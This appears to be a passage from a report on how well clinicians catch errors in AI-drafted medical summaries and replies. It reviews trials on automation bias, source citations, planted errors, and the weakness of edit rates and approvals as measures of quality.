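Two independent searches of the same summaries would allow a rough estimate. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count cases of a disease from incomplete lists. Suppose clinicians report 20 faulty summaries from one month, and a second team that hasn't seen the reports rereads that month's summaries and finds 30. Ten summaries are on both lists. The second team found half of the clinicians' cases, so if it also found half of all the others, the total is about 60:

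total = 20 × 30 / 10 = 60

The two lists contain 40 different summaries, which leaves about 20 that nobody found.

The estimate assumes that a fault found in one search is no more likely to turn up in the other. But both groups will tend to notice conspicuous faults, such as an impossible dose, so the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If neither group reads the procedure note that mentions the biopsy, the biopsy's omission will not be on either list, and the formula can't recover it.

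## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch the errors

In the capture-recapture example, clinicians reported only 20 of about 60 faulty summaries. To learn what share reviewers really catch, researchers have to test them the way they test automated checkers. A clinician's signature is usually the last check before a summary enters the record. Even a reviewer who notices a fault can save the wrong version, as happened in London.

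Evaluation loops also rely on clinicians to say which outputs were right, such as through the physicians' ratings in the MedAgentBrief pilot or the thumbs-up clicks in ChatEHR. When a clinician misses an error, the error enters the patient's record, and the loop may also count the draft as correct.

### Errors in emergency discharge documents

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial of how many of a model's errors clinicians removed in normal work. Researchers at a paediatric emergency department randomised 153 children being discharged and analysed 117. Staff assembled 59 of the discharge documents from a standard template. An open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers drafted the other 58, and clinicians reviewed the drafts before signing them.

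The clinicians removed 18 of the 22 unsupported additions in the drafts, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations the model had expanded wrongly. The samples are small (the 95% intervals are roughly 61 to 93% and 13 to 48%), but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A wrong expansion is probably harder to notice because it replaces something that is in the notes. Suppose a doctor writes "PE" in the invented patient's notes, meaning a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung, common with pneumonia), and the agent expands it to "pulmonary embolism" (a clot in the lung). The reader remembers seeing "PE" and moves on. The next doctor may then restart apixaban to treat a clot the patient never had.

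None of the 117 final records had a discrepancy that the researchers rated seriously consequential. That is reassuring, but with only 58 AI-assisted documents, the true rate could still be about 5%. The trial took place at a single centre, and the analysis excluded nearly a quarter of the randomised children. Yesil gives no figures for omissions, so the trial can't show how often a clinician would notice a missing biopsy.

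### Errors in draft replies to patients

Reviewers did worse in a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patient messages, including four with errors. On average, they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four.

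Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelt a drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only five caught the ketoacidosis, although the child had textbook signs. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance.

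The study had no group of physicians who wrote their own replies, so it doesn't show how many of these mistakes physicians would have made without a draft. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI medical advice, likewise warns that people may be more likely to accept a model's errors when it is usually right. In the simulation, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. If only 2% of an agent's summaries contain a serious error, a reviewer on the ward has even less reason to expect one.

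Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But these errors may be easier to catch than a language model's. A misheard word often makes a sentence nonsensical, and the doctor may remember what was said, whereas a language model's mistakes usually make sense and may contradict an entry the doctor has never seen.

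### Randomised trials of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it independently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey that covered aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the bias to limited attention. People skip checks more often when they have a lot to think about, as doctors do on a ward round.

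*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of this bias with a language model. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers inserted errors into one group's recommendations for three of the six cases and left the other group's unaltered. About 70% of the doctors consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

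*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points.

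Some of that loss may have causes other than automation bias. The comparison group received good advice on those three cases, so a doctor who noticed and ignored every error would still have had less help. Because the trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, its results don't show how much of the loss came from following bad advice and how much came from lacking good advice.

### Source citations beside the answer

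Many summarising tools show the source of each claim so that readers can check it. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, added source links after a study of AI-drafted discharge summaries. In the study, residents edited a smaller share of the AI drafts, while the senior doctors who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in them.

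Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, provide the best evidence on how doctors use citations. They built CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

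Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Because each physician answered before seeing CORA's advice, the study can show when they were misled:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
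| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When CORA was wrong but physicians judged that its sources supported it, they gave up a correct answer 15 times out of 23. This doesn't prove that the citations misled them, because physicians already persuaded by CORA's answer may have read the sources more generously. All of the physicians saw citations, so the study also can't show whether they would have done better or worse without them.

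Physicians' judgements of whether the sources supported an answer still helped predict whether CORA was right. Three physicians had rated the sources for 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where the majority found at least one supporting source, and on 65.8% of the others. An answer without a supporting source is therefore worth checking more closely.

Those figures also imply that CORA alone answered about 87.5% of the 192 questions correctly. The physicians using CORA scored lower, at 82.6%, but on a larger set of questions. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two randomised trials in which physicians working with a model also did not clearly outperform the model alone. A hospital therefore can't assume that a doctor's final version is more accurate than the model's draft.

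No published study seems to have compared how well reviewers check patient summaries with and without citations. In the invented summary, a link beside the creatinine value would open a real laboratory result of 78, and only the date would show the error. A link beside the apixaban dose could open a progress note from this week into which a doctor had copied the old dose. Showing each source's date next to the claim would help reviewers catch the first error but not the second. The summary omits the biopsy, so there is no sentence about it to attach a link to.

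### Highlighting, warnings and planted errors

Highlighting doubtful passages could direct reviewers' limited attention to errors, but it could also discourage them from reading the rest. Suppose 20 summaries each contain a serious error, and reviewers without highlighting find about seven of them. Suppose also that reviewers with highlighting read only the marked passages and correct every error there. If the checker marks 80% of the errors, they find 16. If it marks 13%, the sensitivity Gupta and colleagues found for misplaced content, they find two or three, which is fewer than without highlighting.

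This has apparently not been tested on clinical summaries. The nearest experiment is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a registered trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences with doctors who use ChatGPT-5.1. The doctors see a figure for the model's usual accuracy and a colour for its confidence in each case. The colour applies to the whole case, so it doesn't direct a reviewer to a particular sentence. Because the trial tests the two signals together, it can't separate their effects.

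Explanations do not reliably help reviewers catch errors. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though some of the explanations contained errors.

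A warning that the draft may contain mistakes is easy to add, but no trial seems to have compared reviewers of clinical summaries with and without one. The doctors in Pakistan had received training, which is far more than a warning, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. Both groups had the same training, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Planted errors might keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. If 2% of summaries contain a serious error, a doctor who signs ten summaries a day will see one about every five days. If the software adds a known error to one draft in 20, the doctor will see a planted error every other day and can learn immediately whether they caught it. The hospital could also estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 percentage points after 200 planted errors.

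No published experiment appears to have planted errors in clinical summaries for reviewers to find. One risk is that a planted error stays in the patient's record, so the software must remove every one before the summary enters the record, even if the doctor signs it unchanged. Another is that if the team plants only invented drugs, reviewers may become good at finding them and pay less attention to abbreviations.

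### What clinicians' edits measure

Developers already use reviewers' behaviour to judge quality. Abridge, which sells an AI scribe, says it monitors "clinician edits, star ratings and free-text feedback" after releasing a model (HealthDay, 2026). It also tests new versions against old ones. Edits are an attractive signal because clinicians make them in the course of their work and software can count them automatically.

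However, a clinician can edit a draft and leave the error in it. In the paediatric trial, clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, yet 20 of the 44 known errors remained. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, at least 65% of physicians missed the error in each faulty draft, but no more than 45% sent that draft unedited. Therefore, at least 20% of physicians edited each faulty draft without correcting the error.

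Edits can also make a note less complete. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency physicians in South Korea wrote discharge notes for 50 cases with and without a model's drafts. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that the edited notes scored higher than notes written by hand, but slightly lower for completeness than the unedited drafts (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5). The lower score isn't necessarily a fault, since the physicians may have removed details that no reader needed. But a system that treats every edit as a correction would learn to omit the same details.

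The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that researchers often measure edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the draft into the final text. Changing "continue apixaban" to "stop apixaban" replaces one word and may prevent a serious bleed, while rewriting the opening sentence in the doctor's own style may replace 20 words and make no difference to the patient.

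Edit distance is more useful for estimating workload. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that compared AI replies with real ones, drawing on 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. The researchers concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply from scratch.

Approval is an even coarser measure. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* reports that 12 doctors, who didn't know who or what had written each summary, approved 92% of AI-generated summaries with only minor changes and 70% of clinicians' summaries. The blinding makes this a fair comparison of what doctors find acceptable. But if errors are harder to notice in fluent writing, approval will favour the more fluent writer.

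### When nobody edits the draft

A doctor may leave a draft unedited because it is correct, or may have signed it without reading it. Suppose two hospitals each produce 1,000 drafts, with at most one fault per draft. Suppose also that doctors edit only to correct faults and find every fault in the drafts they read.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 50 | 250 |
| Drafts that doctors read | 1,000 | 200 |
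| Drafts that doctors corrected | 50 | 50 |
| Unedited drafts | 950 | 950 |
| Faulty summaries after signing | 0 | 200 |

Both hospitals have an edit rate of 5%, so a vendor who monitors only edits can't tell them apart. If Hospital B's doctors became busier and read only 100 drafts, the edit rate would fall to 2.5%, and the vendor might report that the agent had improved.

If Hospital B uses the signed summaries as its gold-standard set, the errors doctors missed will also distort its evaluations, because 200 of the reference answers will be wrong. The current agent would score 95%, because doctors signed 950 of its drafts unchanged. A new agent that made no mistakes would match only the 800 correct summaries and score 80%. The hospital would therefore reject the new agent and keep the current one, which gets a quarter of its summaries wrong.

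In practice, the wrong answers would also cluster among the faults reviewers find hardest to see. If the team at the paediatric emergency department had built a test set from its signed documents, the set would have contained 16 of the 22 wrong abbreviations but only 4 of the 22 unsupported additions. An agent that expanded every abbreviation correctly would lose marks on those 16.

Logs of how long the doctor had the draft open can reveal some unread drafts. A 235-word summary takes about a minute to read, so a signature after five seconds is strong evidence that the doctor didn't read it. A longer time is much weaker evidence of reading, since the doctor may have left the draft open while answering the phone.

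Yesil recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the final records to find errors that survived the review. This works only if the person comparing them can recognise the errors, so experts need to check a random sample of unedited summaries against the record, without relying on the signature. A sample of 100 would be enough to tell the two hospitals apart, because the experts would expect to find no faulty summaries at Hospital A and about 21 at Hospital B.
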